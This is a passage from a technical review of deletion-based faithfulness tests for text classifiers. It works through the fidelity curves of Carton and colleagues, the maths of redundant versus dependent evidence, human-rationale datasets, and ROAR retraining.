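A model may also keep some of its accuracy after a deletion because a second sentence supports the claim as well as the first. Repeating the deletion removes that sentence too if the model cites it next. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, GPT-4o-mini kept 37% of its accuracy after one round but only about 1% after four. Memorised knowledge would still have been available in the fourth round, so some of the accuracy kept after the first may well have come from evidence still in the text. A model might also give up because few sentences are left. On FEVER the same model kept 22% after four rounds, which fits the memory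 explanation better. The authors acknowledge that redundant evidence and incomplete annotations make the two explanations hard to separate.

Incomplete annotation also complicates REAL, a training method proposed as a remedy. REAL shows a model each claim once with the full text and the correct answer, and once with the annotated evidence deleted and "not enough information" as the answer. But annotators usually mark enough evidence to settle a claim, not all of it. The shortened text may still support the claim, in which case the training penalises a correct answer.

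Deng and colleagues therefore had three language models look for further evidence and added the sentences that most of them picked. They trained models with and without the additions, and with and without the shortened texts. The table gives each model's F1 score for citing the right sentences on Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate. Wrong citations and missed evidence both lower F1, and a perfect score is 100.

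| Training texts | Original evidence | With added evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full texts only | 44.72 | 66.65 |
| Full and shortened texts | 41.26 | 66.68 |

The authors attribute the low 41.26 to evidence left behind in the shortened texts, but their own results suggest this is at most a small part of the reason. The added evidence helped almost as much when there were no shortened texts, so most of the gain probably came from showing the model more complete citations.

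The full REAL method made models far more sensitive to deletion. On FEVER, the trained Llama model kept less than 1% of its accuracy after the first round. Deng and colleagues treat this as nearly ideal, but that holds only if no other evidence remains. If a second sentence still supports the claim, a good fact-checking model should cite that sentence and keep its verdict, yet their metrics would score it below a model that abandoned its verdict.

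## How random ablation of a rationale exposes redundancy

A test can distinguish model one (either insult is enough) from model two (both are needed) only if it removes one of A and B while keeping the other. Carton and colleagues proposed removing randomly chosen tokens from the rationale, scoring what is left, and repeating this with more and more tokens removed. They call the results fidelity curves and drew them for the human rationales in their six datasets.

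### The procedure

For one text and one rationale, the steps are:

1. Run the classifier on the full text and on an empty one to get the null difference.
2. Take a removal rate *r* from the list 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, which makes 21 rates.
3. Remove a randomly chosen share *r* of the rationale's tokens and return them to the rest of the text.
4. Compute the normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the shortened rationale.
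5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 over several trials with different random choices, and average each score.
6. Do the same for every rate, then plot average sufficiency and average comprehensiveness against *r*.

When step 3 removes a token from the rationale, it changes the token's 1 to a 0, so the token joins the rest of the text. Every word therefore stays in either the sufficiency input or the comprehensiveness input. For example, if a trial removes insult B from {A, B}, the sufficiency run uses A alone, and the comprehensiveness run uses B and the eight harmless words.

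The instruction to remove "r fraction of tokens" fits two slightly different procedures. One removes an exact number of tokens, rounded where necessary, and the other removes each token independently with probability *r*, so the number removed varies from trial to trial. The difference hardly matters for a long rationale, but when a rationale has only two words, the exact version can only remove no words, one word or both, so most of the 21 rates have to be rounded.

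Both curves start at the ordinary scores of the whole rationale. They end at 0 because the rationale is empty at an ablation rate of 1, so the information is in their shape between those points.

### Four patterns

Carton and colleagues expect four properties of a rationale to produce four combinations of fast and slow drops:

| Property | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
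| Brevity | Fast drop | Fast drop | Every token is useful, so each removal weakens the rationale and strengthens the rest of the text |
| Redundancy | Slow drop | Fast drop | The remaining tokens are still enough, but so is the token that went back to the rest |
| Irrelevance | Slow drop | Slow drop | Most removed tokens make no difference to either input |
| Dependency | Fast drop | Slow drop | The remaining tokens have lost a partner, and the returned token has no partner in the rest |

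They don't define how fast a "fast" drop is. A reasonable threshold is the straight line 1 − *r*. If every word of a fully sufficient and comprehensive rationale adds a fixed amount to the probability, then removing a fifth of the words removes a fifth of the effect on average, and both curves follow this line. A drop is then fast if its curve is below the line and slow if it is above. When a curve starts at 0.4 instead of 1, it makes sense to divide it by 0.4 before comparing it with the line.

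The two insults show the middle of the table working as intended. Remove one word from {A, B}, and the two models give opposite results:

| Model | p, remaining insult alone | p, other insult and the rest | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (either insult is enough) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| Two (needs both insults) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

Before the removal, the pair scored 1 on both metrics under both models.

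The result is nearly as clear for the points-based classifier, which starts at −3 and adds 6 for each insult. With one insult removed, sufficiency is 0.95 and comprehensiveness is 0.05, so the pair looks redundant. If each insult adds only 3 points, one insult gives a probability of 0.50 and two give 0.95, which makes both scores 0.50. If each adds 2 points, sufficiency falls to 0.32 and comprehensiveness rises to 0.68, and the pair looks mildly dependent. All three classifiers add up points, but they differ in how close one insult gets them to certainty. The curves therefore measure redundancy in the final probability, which may differ from how the classifier combines the words internally. A very confident classifier will tend to show more of this redundancy.

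### Formulas for several words

Simple formulas describe how the curves should look with more than two words. The calculations from here on are not in the paper by Carton and colleagues, but they follow from its definitions. Suppose a rationale contains *m* one-word pieces of evidence, the rest of the text contains none, and each word is removed independently at rate *r*. The classifier is all-or-nothing, like models one and two.

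If the words are redundant, the shortened rationale keeps its full effect unless all *m* words are gone, which happens with probability *r*^*m*. Comprehensiveness is harder to keep. A single word that returns to the rest of the text is enough to restore the prediction there, so comprehensiveness stays at 1 only if all *m* words remain in the rationale. The averages are:

- Redundant evidence: sufficiency = 1 − *r*^*m*, comprehensiveness = (1 − *r*)^*m*
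- Dependent evidence: sufficiency = (1 − *r*)^*m*, comprehensiveness = 1 − *r*^*m*

When the evidence is dependent, the two expressions switch places, because the rationale supports the prediction only if it keeps every word, and the rest of the text cannot support it if even one of those words is missing.

The same arithmetic predicts when machines with spare parts break down. NIST, the US standards agency, sets it out in a handbook chapter called *Assessing Product Reliability*. A parallel system works as long as any one component does, and a series system fails when the first component fails. The chapter also covers systems that need at least some minimum number of working components. A classifier can behave like that too, for instance by calling a comment abusive only if it contains at least two of three insults. With three words, the formulas give:

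| Evidence | Sufficiency, r = 0.2 | Comprehensiveness, r = 0.2 | Sufficiency, r = 0.5 | Comprehensiveness, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant (any one is enough) | 0.992 | 0.512 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Dependent (all three needed) | 0.512 | 0.992 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Any two of three | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Straight line 1 − r | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Redundancy and dependency are easy to tell apart, even when only a fifth of the words are removed. The "any two of three" case is harder to classify because it combines redundancy (one word is spare) with dependency (no word works alone), and the four-pattern table has no row for that combination. At a removal rate of 0.2, both of its curves are above the straight line, so the table would classify it as irrelevance, although each of the three words can matter.

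### What the second curve adds

In all four rows, the comprehensiveness column can be worked out from the sufficiency formula. This is true whenever the rest of the text holds no evidence:

- Comprehensiveness at rate *r* = 1 − sufficiency at rate (1 − *r*)

When a trial moves some words from the rationale to the rest of the text, the comprehensiveness run is in effect a run on those words alone, because the rest has no effect on the classifier. If those words achieve 30% of the full text's effect, comprehensiveness is 0.70. A trial at rate *r* removes each word with probability *r*, and a trial at rate 1 − *r* keeps each word with probability *r*. The words removed in the first trial are therefore, on average, like the words kept in the second. Limiting both scores to between 0 and 1 doesn't change this, because the limits apply to both in the same way.

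Under these conditions, the comprehensiveness curve is the sufficiency curve turned upside down and read from right to left, so it adds no further evidence. The "fast drop" in comprehensiveness that is supposed to confirm redundancy is the late, steep fall of the sufficiency curve read in reverse.

The symmetry also changes how to interpret two fast drops. With no evidence outside the rationale, they require a sufficiency curve that falls early, levels off and falls again at the end. Averaging over a mixed dataset can produce this shape. If half the texts have three redundant words and the other half have three dependent ones, both average curves are at 0.752 at a rate of 0.2, which is below the straight line. A reader using the table would interpret this as brevity and miss both the redundancy and the dependency.

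The second curve, comprehensiveness, is useful when the rationale interacts with words outside it. Suppose a classifier needs a word outside the rationale as well as evidence inside it. Sufficiency is then 0 at every rate, because the outside word is never present in that run, so the sufficiency curve gives no information about the words inside. Comprehensiveness falls as (1 − *r*)³ if any one of three inside words is enough to complete the evidence, and as 1 − *r*³ if all three are needed. For the e-SNLI rationale of two verbs, which alone gave the prediction almost no support, only the comprehensiveness curve could have an informative shape.

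If the words outside the rationale only add a fixed amount to the probability, the second curve equals the starting sufficiency minus the sufficiency at rate 1 − *r*, as long as neither score reaches its limits. A departure from this prediction suggests that the rationale and the rest of the text overlap or depend on each other.

### Padding and brevity

Carton and colleagues introduced the curves partly to detect rationales full of irrelevant words. They expected such a rationale to lose sufficiency slowly, since many of the removed tokens would contribute nothing. That expectation doesn't hold when the horizontal axis is a rate.

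If a rationale consists of one decisive word, that word survives ablation at rate *r* with probability 1 − *r*, so both curves follow the straight line. Adding irrelevant words to the rationale, whether nine or ninety-nine, does not change either curve, because the decisive word is just as likely to survive and nothing else affects the scores. Each word removed from a padded rationale is less likely to be the decisive one, but at a given rate the procedure removes more words, and the two effects cancel.

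The same is true of redundant and dependent words, as long as each word is removed independently, because the formulas depend on *m*, the number of words that matter, and not on the length of the rationale. If the procedure instead removes an exact number of words, padding does shift the curves. Two redundant insults have a sufficiency of 1 and a comprehensiveness of 0 when exactly one of them is removed. With eight irrelevant words added and five of the ten removed, the scores are 0.78 and 0.22. Padding makes the pair look less redundant here, but doesn't produce the two slow drops that the table associates with irrelevance.

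Plotting the scores against the number of words removed solves most of the problem. The next table compares this with plotting them against the removal rate. The middle columns give the average scores after removing exactly one word, and the last two give the scores when each word is removed independently with probability 0.5.

| Rationale | Sufficiency, one word removed | Comprehensiveness, one word removed | Sufficiency, r = 0.5 | Comprehensiveness, r = 0.5 |
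|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive word | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same plus nine irrelevant words | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two redundant words | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| The same plus eight irrelevant words | 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Two dependent words | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The same plus eight irrelevant words | 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Padding does not change the last two columns, but the one-word scores differ for all six rationales. On this reading, the rows for brevity and irrelevance in the four-pattern table are correct, because both scores drop quickly for the single decisive word and slowly for its padded version.

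Later work on a related metric supports counting words. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani et al., 2024) also removes random parts of an explanation, but caps the number of removed elements at a fixed share of the whole input. Suppose an attribution method correctly ranks the ten influential words of a 100-word text at the top, and the procedure removes half of the rationale, up to five words. With a ten-word rationale, it removes five influential words. With longer rationales it still removes five words, but on average only 2.5 of them are influential if the rationale has 20 words, and only one if it has 50. The effect on the prediction therefore shrinks as uninfluential words are added to the rationale. Without the cap, the procedure would remove half of the influential words on average in all three cases, so the metric would not detect the padding.

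Zheng and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the rationale gets longer, the expected drop in accuracy rises until the rationale is the size of the most influential group of elements, and later falls. The turning point can therefore show how long the rationale should have been. The proof assumes that elements come in distinct tiers of influence, that elements within a tier are interchangeable, and that the attribution method ranks the tiers correctly. Real texts rarely meet the second condition, because words such as "not" and "recommend" are not interchangeable.

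Their method, which was not designed to expose redundancy, builds on *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023), which removes random parts of an explanation so that the altered inputs stay closer to the model's training data. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) still lists both methods among the current answers to the problem of unnatural inputs. A text with half its words missing is also unnatural, so some of the fall in a fidelity curve may come from the damage to the text rather than the lost evidence.

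Counting the words removed also has drawbacks. The average human rationale is 5 words long in e-SNLI and 82 in the film reviews, so removing five words deletes an entire average rationale in e-SNLI but only about 6% of one in the film reviews. Using a rate makes the datasets easier to compare.

Counting does not distinguish every pair of cases either. If ten words each supply a tenth of the effect, removing one at random gives an average score of 0.9. The average is the same if one word is decisive and the other nine are irrelevant. But in the first case every trial scores 0.9, while in the second, nine out of ten score 1 and the other scores 0. Keeping the scores of individual trials is therefore worthwhile, and it requires no further runs of the classifier.

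### How many trials and model runs

The basic normalised scores need four runs of the classifier, which also give the endpoints of the curves. Each of the 19 rates in between needs two runs per trial, so the total number of runs is 38 times the number of trials, plus four. Ten trials take 384 runs, and a hundred take 3,804.

Carton and colleagues average over "several trials". A few trials are plenty for describing a dataset, but an individual explanation needs a hundred or more, or a different approach. Each score is between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the standard error of an average over ten trials can be as high as 0.16. That is too much for judging a single text, where a score of 0.65 instead of 0.8 might turn a slow drop into a fast one. Over 1,000 texts with ten trials each, the random choice of words adds a standard error of at most 0.005 to the average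 curve.

For short rationales, it is better to try every selection of words. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) notes that *n* input variables can be masked in 2^*n* ways. A five-word rationale therefore has 32 selections, which take 64 runs at two runs each, far fewer than the 384 needed for ten random trials at every rate. The resulting curves have no sampling error. A ten-word rationale takes 2,048 runs, but an 82-word film-review rationale has about 5 × 10²⁴ selections, which is too many to run.

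The same technical note also breaks a network's output into AND and OR interactions, the formal counterparts of dependency and redundancy. These would show which words are redundant with each other, whereas a curve only shows that some are. There are up to 2^*n* interactions of each type, so the method looks for a small set that still accounts for the output.

Leave-one-out, which deletes one piece of the input at a time, takes relatively little compute. *AttriBoT* (2024), a collection of methods for speeding it up, counts one run for each piece plus one for the full input, and considers even that impractical for very large language models with long inputs. Ordinary leave-one-out misses redundant evidence. But applied to the rationale, with each removed word returned to the rest, it gives the one-word columns of the padding table. This takes 24 runs for a ten-word rationale, and seems like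 a good first step before drawing any curves. It won't catch everything, though. Under "any two of three", removing one word leaves both scores at 1, and they fall to 0 only when a second word is removed.

*ContextCite* (2024) also needs few runs, and finds that 32 random ablations are enough even with many sources. It estimates how much each source in a language model's input contributed to a statement by removing each source with probability ½ in each run, then fitting a linear model in which the sources' effects add up and only a few are nonzero. Under these assumptions, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources.

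A linear model can give redundant and dependent evidence the same weights. Suppose we keep each of the two insults with probability ½ and fit a linear model to the resulting sufficiency scores. Under model one, where either insult is enough, average sufficiency is 1 when A is present and 0.5 when it is absent, so A gets a weight of 0.5. Under model two, where both insults are needed, the averages are 0.5 and 0, so A again gets 0.5. The overall average, which a fidelity curve plots, does distinguish the two models. It is 0.75 for model one and 0.25 for model two.

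### Words or sentences

Carton and colleagues split the text at spaces and remove individual words. They do this even for FEVER and MultiRC, where annotators marked whole sentences and rationales average 54 and 70 words, respectively.

Removing words instead of sentences can reverse the result. Suppose a rationale has two 20-word sentences, either of which is enough for the prediction, and a sentence is useless if any of its words is missing. Removing whole sentences at a rate of 0.2 gives a sufficiency of 0.96 and a comprehensiveness of 0.64, which indicates redundancy. If the procedure removes words at the same rate, each sentence has only about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) of surviving intact. Sufficiency falls to 0.02, and comprehensiveness rises to almost exactly 1 because a complete sentence practically never returns to the rest of the text. The same rationale now shows the pattern for dependency.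 Word-level removal has this bias because it mixes dependency within sentences with whatever relation holds between them, though the effect will be milder in practice, since no real classifier needs every word of a sentence.

Language models split text even more finely. *SelfElicit* (2025), a method for highlighting relevant evidence in a model's input, did worse on every dataset when it highlighted tokens instead of sentences. In the paper's example, the model may split the year "2002" into "200" and "2", so the method highlights only "200". Random ablation of tokens would leave many such fragments.

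Removing whole sentences is not always better than removing words, though. A MultiRC rationale has two to four sentences, so there are at most 16 subsets to try, which makes an exact calculation easy but leaves a curve with only a few points. A one-sentence rationale can't be divided, and removing whole sentences can't reveal irrelevant words within them. Words are the natural unit for abusive comments and short review snippets, where a single word can be a complete piece of evidence. For fact-checking, it makes more sense to remove sentences first, and then words within any sentence that turns out to matter.

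### Copies outside the rationale

Random ablation removes words only from the rationale, so it can't remove copies of the evidence elsewhere in the text. Suppose a comment has four insults, any one of which is enough, and the rationale covers three. Sufficiency follows 1 − *r*³, which correctly shows that those three are redundant with one another. Comprehensiveness is 0 at every rate because the fourth insult always remains in the rest of the text. Comprehensiveness would be almost as flat for the Wikipedia comment whose human rationale missed a second attack.

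The basic scores already show that such a copy exists, but the curve doesn't show where it is or how many there are. Finding out requires removing words from the rest of the text as well.

With a language model, the redundant copy of the evidence may be in the model's memory rather than in the text. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether deleting retrieved documents can show which source a model used for a claim. Its measure is AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Across six models, removing one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667, with the lowest score on Qwen2.5-7B. *ContextCite*'s method did no better on that model, scoring 0.507 with 64 random ablations per claim (uncertainty interval 0.413 to 0.605). The paper's explanation is that a model can produce the same answer from the remaining sources or from memory, so deletion has little effect whichever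 source it used. Removing all the documents at once eliminates the remaining sources, and this raised the scores to between 0.619 and 0.751, but the model could still draw on what it memorised in training.

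## What random ablation found in human rationales

Carton and colleagues designed fidelity curves in 2020 to study human rationales, not to rank attribution methods. In three of their six datasets (WikiAttack, SST and Movie), the classifier reads a single text. In the other three, it must relate a text to a question, a claim or a second sentence.

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Where the rationales come from | Words per text | Words per rationale |
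|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | Whether a Wikipedia comment contains a personal attack | Annotators marked every attack | 52 | 6.5 |
| SST | Whether a snippet of a film review is positive | A program extracted them from people's ratings of phrases | 19 | 6.5 |
| Movie | Whether a whole film review is positive | Annotators marked convincing phrases, but not necessarily all of them | 774 | 82 |
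| MultiRC | Whether an answer to a question about a text is true | The two to four sentences needed for the answer | 322 | 70 |
| FEVER | Whether a Wikipedia passage supports or refutes a claim | One continuous piece of the passage, plus the claim | 321 | 54 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Annotators marked all relevant words | 21 | 5 |

The SST rationales are unusual because a program derived them from sentiment ratings, rather than people choosing them as explanations. People had rated the sentiment of every phrase in each snippet, from single words up to the whole snippet. The program kept a phrase if its rating was stronger than that of every smaller phrase inside it. The rationales therefore include every strongly worded phrase.

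The authors trained RoBERTa, logistic regression, random forests and an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word. They plotted the curves only for RoBERTa.

Human rationales often scored poorly even before any ablation. Raw comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5 with RoBERTa and far lower with the older statistical classifiers. The film reviews' high score was a surprise, and so was MultiRC's fourth place, because the authors expected both datasets' rationales to be incomplete. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they list MultiRC's rationales among the complete ones. Researchers often judge a model's rationales against human ones, so the authors warn against treating human rationales as a gold standard without checking them first.

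### The curves

| Dataset | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | The authors' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie | Slow drop | Fast drop | Redundancy, the clearest case |
| WikiAttack | Slow drop | Fast drop | Redundancy |
| SST | Slow drop | Fast drop | Redundancy |
| e-SNLI | Fast drop | Mostly slow drop | Dependency |
| MultiRC | Fast drop | Mostly slow drop | Dependency |
| FEVER | Fast drop | Fast drop | "Irrelevance", then dependency |

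Most of this is plausible. Film reviewers usually give several reasons for their verdict, and any one of them may be enough for a classifier. In e-SNLI, the evidence is often a pair of words. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which "five" children are playing in one sentence and "ten" in the other. The human rationale is those two numbers, and both are needed for the contradiction.

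Movie may have appeared the most redundant partly because its rationales are long. If any one piece of evidence is enough and half the pieces are removed at random, the formula in the previous section gives an average sufficiency of 0.75 with two pieces and 0.996 with eight. A typical film review has about eight highlighted phrases.

Carton and colleagues interpret FEVER inconsistently. They write that its two fast drops indicate irrelevance, but in their table of patterns two fast drops indicate brevity, and irrelevance requires two slow ones. In the next paragraph they group FEVER with e-SNLI and MultiRC as showing dependency. They may have meant "brevity" instead of "irrelevance", but that would mean nearly every word of a 54-word rationale is useful, which is hard to believe of whole passages. The two fast drops could also come from averaging over redundant and dependent texts. Plotting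 a separate curve for each text would show whether they do.

### Task type or annotation

The single-text tasks all came out as redundant, and the authors suggest that the nature of the tasks explains this. They acknowledge that six datasets are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the annotation instructions or the peculiarities of each dataset.

Asking annotators for all the evidence does not explain the redundancy. The e-SNLI instructions asked for all of it and the Movie instructions did not, yet the Movie rationales had a lot of redundancy and the e-SNLI rationales had little.

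Other differences are harder to rule out. In MultiRC and FEVER, annotators marked whole sentences or passages, and removing single words from them can make even redundant sentences look dependent. The single-text datasets don't have this problem.

The rationales in MultiRC and FEVER also include the question or claim, as Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) note in a follow-up paper, *What to Learn, and How*. The 2020 paper describes no exception for these words, so random ablation presumably removed parts of the claim along with parts of the evidence. Evidence is of little use without the claim, so the format itself creates some dependency between parts of the rationale. This may also help explain why comprehensiveness was generally higher in the three tasks with two texts, since deleting the rationale deletes the question too.

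So e-SNLI is the only one of these three datasets where the dependency can't come from either source. It seems reasonable to conclude that e-SNLI rationales contain a lot of dependency, but not that rationales for this type of task generally do.

A better test would have people annotate the same texts under different instructions. Kamp and colleagues come close to this with HateXplain, a dataset of offensive posts in which several people highlighted each text. They made one set of rationales from the words that at least one annotator highlighted and another from the words that all of them highlighted. The larger rationales had better ERASER sufficiency with all four models tested. Keeping more words would tend to improve the score anyway, but the comparison shows that annotation choices can change the results when the task stays the same. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations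 and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) lists differences in the number of annotators and the detail of their instructions as a limitation of comparing existing datasets.

### No known answer and only one main model

The 2020 experiment had no independent check on whether its curves were right, because nobody knew which words RoBERTa had relied on or which of them it treated as interchangeable. The authors judged the curves by eye, describing drops as "relatively" fast or "mostly" slow without a threshold. Zheng and colleagues validated their metric in a better way, by randomly damaging an explanation method's output by increasing amounts, so that they knew the correct ranking in advance. A similar check for fidelity curves would use a classifier with a known rule, such as "either insult is enough", and test whether the curves recover it.

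Another weakness is that redundancy depends on the classifier as well as the text, and the curves come from one main model. Fayyaz and colleagues masked human rationales in short professional biographies and counted how often a language model changed its prediction of the person's medical occupation. Mistral-7B changed its prediction in 44% of cases before further training on the task and in 14% afterwards. After training, masking the entire text changed the prediction in 85% of cases, so the model still relied on the biographies. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to use more cues outside the human rationale. If so, training made the highlighted words more redundant, even though the text and highlighting stayed the same.

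### Later uses of fidelity curves

Few researchers seem to have used fidelity curves since 2020, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the six-dataset experiment on a language model from 2025 or 2026.

The closest follow-up is *What to Learn, and How*, which shares two authors with the original. It tests BERT on MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI by randomly dropping words from the human rationales, adding words from the rest of the text, or doing both. It measures accuracy instead of the two standard scores. On MultiRC, BERT was right 68% of the time with the full text and 74% with only the human rationale. The rationale kept its advantage until about 40% of its words were dropped. Adding the same number of irrelevant words reduced accuracy much less.

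On FEVER and e-SNLI, rationales had to keep more than 90% of their words to do as well as the full text. MultiRC rationales could lose more, but that doesn't show they are more redundant, because they started six points ahead of the full text. FEVER rationales started slightly behind it, and e-SNLI rationales far behind. Without a comprehensiveness curve, the experiment also can't show whether the removed words were redundant or irrelevant.

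Carton, Kanoria and Tan also repeated the test after training BERT on rationales as well as full texts. On e-SNLI, dropping words from the rationale now did less harm than adding irrelevant ones, the reverse of the earlier result. Some of the fast drop in the original e-SNLI curve may therefore have occurred because RoBERTa wasn't trained on stripped-down texts. The follow-up didn't cover any single-text tasks, so the redundancy found in those tasks, the more distinctive half of the 2020 result, still hasn't been directly retested. They expected human rationales for sentiment to contain redundant evidence, because sentiment is often scattered through a text, but left this for future work.

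Other papers use parts of the idea for different purposes. *AutoCAD* (2022) masks a growing share of the words inside or outside its automatically identified rationales and trains a classifier on the masked texts. Accuracy fell more sharply when the masked words came from the rationales, which suggests that the method had found useful words but doesn't show whether they were redundant. *Verbosity-Aware Rationale Reduction* (2024) is closer to the original idea. It removes increasing numbers of sentences from a language model's written reasoning, either at random or from one end, and measures how much less likely the correct answer becomes. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) scores each step of such reasoning in misinformation detection and keeps only the highest-scoring steps. Neither of these last two papers plots the pair of curves that distinguishes redundancy from dependency.

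Most later work on human rationales still deletes them once. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) apply the 2020 formulas to cancer pathology reports. Specialists had highlighted the evidence for where each cancer started, usually about 14 words in a report of nearly 600. Sufficiency was similar to the 2020 results, but comprehensiveness was lower. The researchers also trained two types of classifier on the reports without the highlighted words. One reached 88.1% accuracy, against 88.5% with the full reports, and the other reached 90.0% either way. The reports evidently contain plenty of other evidence, although a classifier trained on full reports might not rely on it.

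In the same study, cancer sites with more training reports had higher sufficiency and lower comprehensiveness. Metzner and colleagues think this is because the classifier was more confident about common sites, not because the rationales differed. That fits the earlier calculation with the points-based classifier, where greater confidence made the same two insults look more redundant.

Samuel Carton returned to human evidence in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025), this time with larger language models and without the curves. He and Elbakian asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to quote the evidence for their answers. When a model missed most of the human evidence, they checked whether it could still answer correctly with that evidence deleted. On MultiRC, both models could do so in about two thirds of these cases. Elbakian and Carton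 conclude that other usable evidence was present, so the model hadn't really missed anything.

This is probably true of many cases, but fewer than the figure suggests. MultiRC answers are either true or false, so a model with no evidence would often be right by guessing. The result also doesn't contradict the dependency in the MultiRC curve, because Elbakian and Carton looked for substitutes outside the human rationale, whereas the curve mainly shows how the words inside it relate to each other.

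### Sufficiency and the value of rationales in training

If sufficiency measured how informative a rationale is, it should help predict which rationales are worth using to train a model. Kamp and colleagues tested this with four small language models on versions of six datasets. They penalised a model during training when its attention weights differed from the human highlighting, and compared it with a copy trained normally. The penalty improved average performance on 6 to 8 of the 14 task versions, depending on the model.

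Sufficiency predicted these gains poorly. For BERT, datasets with better ERASER sufficiency tended to benefit more (a correlation of −0.49, where negative is the expected direction), but with only six datasets this could easily be chance. The other three models showed a weak relation or none.

Contrary to expectations, models generally did better on the 10% of texts with the worst sufficiency than on the 10% with the best. For BERT trained with the penalty, the gap was 62 percentage points on the task where the penalty had helped most and 15 on the task where it had helped least. This is one reason Kamp and colleagues treat the score as a measure of the context's influence.

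Some of this gap probably comes from how sufficiency is calculated, though. The score measures the drop in the probability of the correct class, not the predicted one. A large drop is only possible if that probability started high, which usually means the classifier was right. So the classifier would tend to be right on the texts with the worst sufficiency even if the score had nothing to do with context.

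Two other attempts to select rationales this way were also disappointing. Carton, Kanoria and Tan trained models to imitate only those human rationales from which BERT could predict the correct answer. This made no significant difference on MultiRC and reduced accuracy on FEVER and e-SNLI, possibly because it left fewer rationales to learn from. Metzner and colleagues added highlighted passages as extra training examples, using either all of them or only those that met a minimum sufficiency score. For their simpler classifier, accuracy was 88.5% without the passages, 88.8% with all of them, and 88.8% or 89.0% with a minimum score. Adding the same number of ordinary labelled reports instead raised accuracy to 90.3%.

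## Unnatural inputs left by deletion and ways to correct for them

A classifier trained on whole film reviews has probably never seen a review that reads only "dull terrible". If its confidence drops on that text, the cause may be missing evidence, or it may be that the text is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Every deletion test so far compares the output on a natural text with the output on an unnatural one, so its score combines the effects of losing evidence and of making the text unnatural.

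Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels held most of the necessary information, but the original network couldn't use it.

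### Why the damage matters for a single model

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this comparison is not enough to discredit deletion tests of a single trained model. If someone removes words and the model's confidence falls, the removal caused the fall. A model trained on shortened text might respond differently, but it would be a different model from the one being tested.

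Their own objection is about how people interpret the score. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned from data to treat as evidence. But the model hasn't learned from inputs unlike its training data, so its output on them depends heavily on things nobody meant to explain, such as its starting weights, the random seed and the training settings. Hase and colleagues call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

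Their example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To test how much a word matters, the researcher replaces it with BERT's mask token. The altered input is the same for every word, a mask token on its own, and the model never saw that input during training. Each word's importance is therefore the difference between the output the model learned for that word and a largely accidental output for the mask token.

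The argument applies equally to sufficiency and comprehensiveness. It is convincing if the reader wants to know what a model has learned, but less so for a developer who wants to know how a deployed model responds to truncated texts, because that developer would want the accidents included.

### Random ablation has the same problem

Carton and colleagues drew their fidelity curves by simply deleting tokens from the inputs to a RoBERTa model trained on full texts. Their curves therefore have the same weakness, which can hide redundancy.

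Suppose model one, for which either of two insults is enough, was never trained on one-word comments and gives every such comment a 0.05 probability of being abusive. The pair {A, B} still scores 1 on both metrics. If random ablation removes B, the sufficiency run contains only A, so sufficiency falls to 0. The comprehensiveness run contains B and the eight harmless words, so comprehensiveness also falls to 0. In the four-pattern table, two fast drops indicate brevity, even though the insults here are redundant.

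This problem usually affects sufficiency more than comprehensiveness. As the removal rate rises, the texts used to measure sufficiency get shorter and more broken, while those used to measure comprehensiveness get their missing words back. The damage therefore tends to make the sufficiency curve fall faster, so evidence looks more dependent or more concise than it is. The slow sufficiency drops for film reviews and personal attacks are more credible than the fast drop for e-SNLI, because damage would normally make them faster.

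### Retraining after removal

The method that Hooker and colleagues propose is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the features of every input in the training and test data.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked features with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training data and measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
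4. Repeat this for larger shares, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen features.

Removing the inputs that a good attribution method ranks highest should lower accuracy faster than removing inputs at random. On three image datasets, the basic gradient methods that Hooker and colleagues tested did no better than random removal. Only two methods clearly beat it, and both combine many noisy estimates.

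They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which four carried the same useful information and twelve carried none. They ranked the useless features as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so the worst possible ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the useful ones were left to remove.

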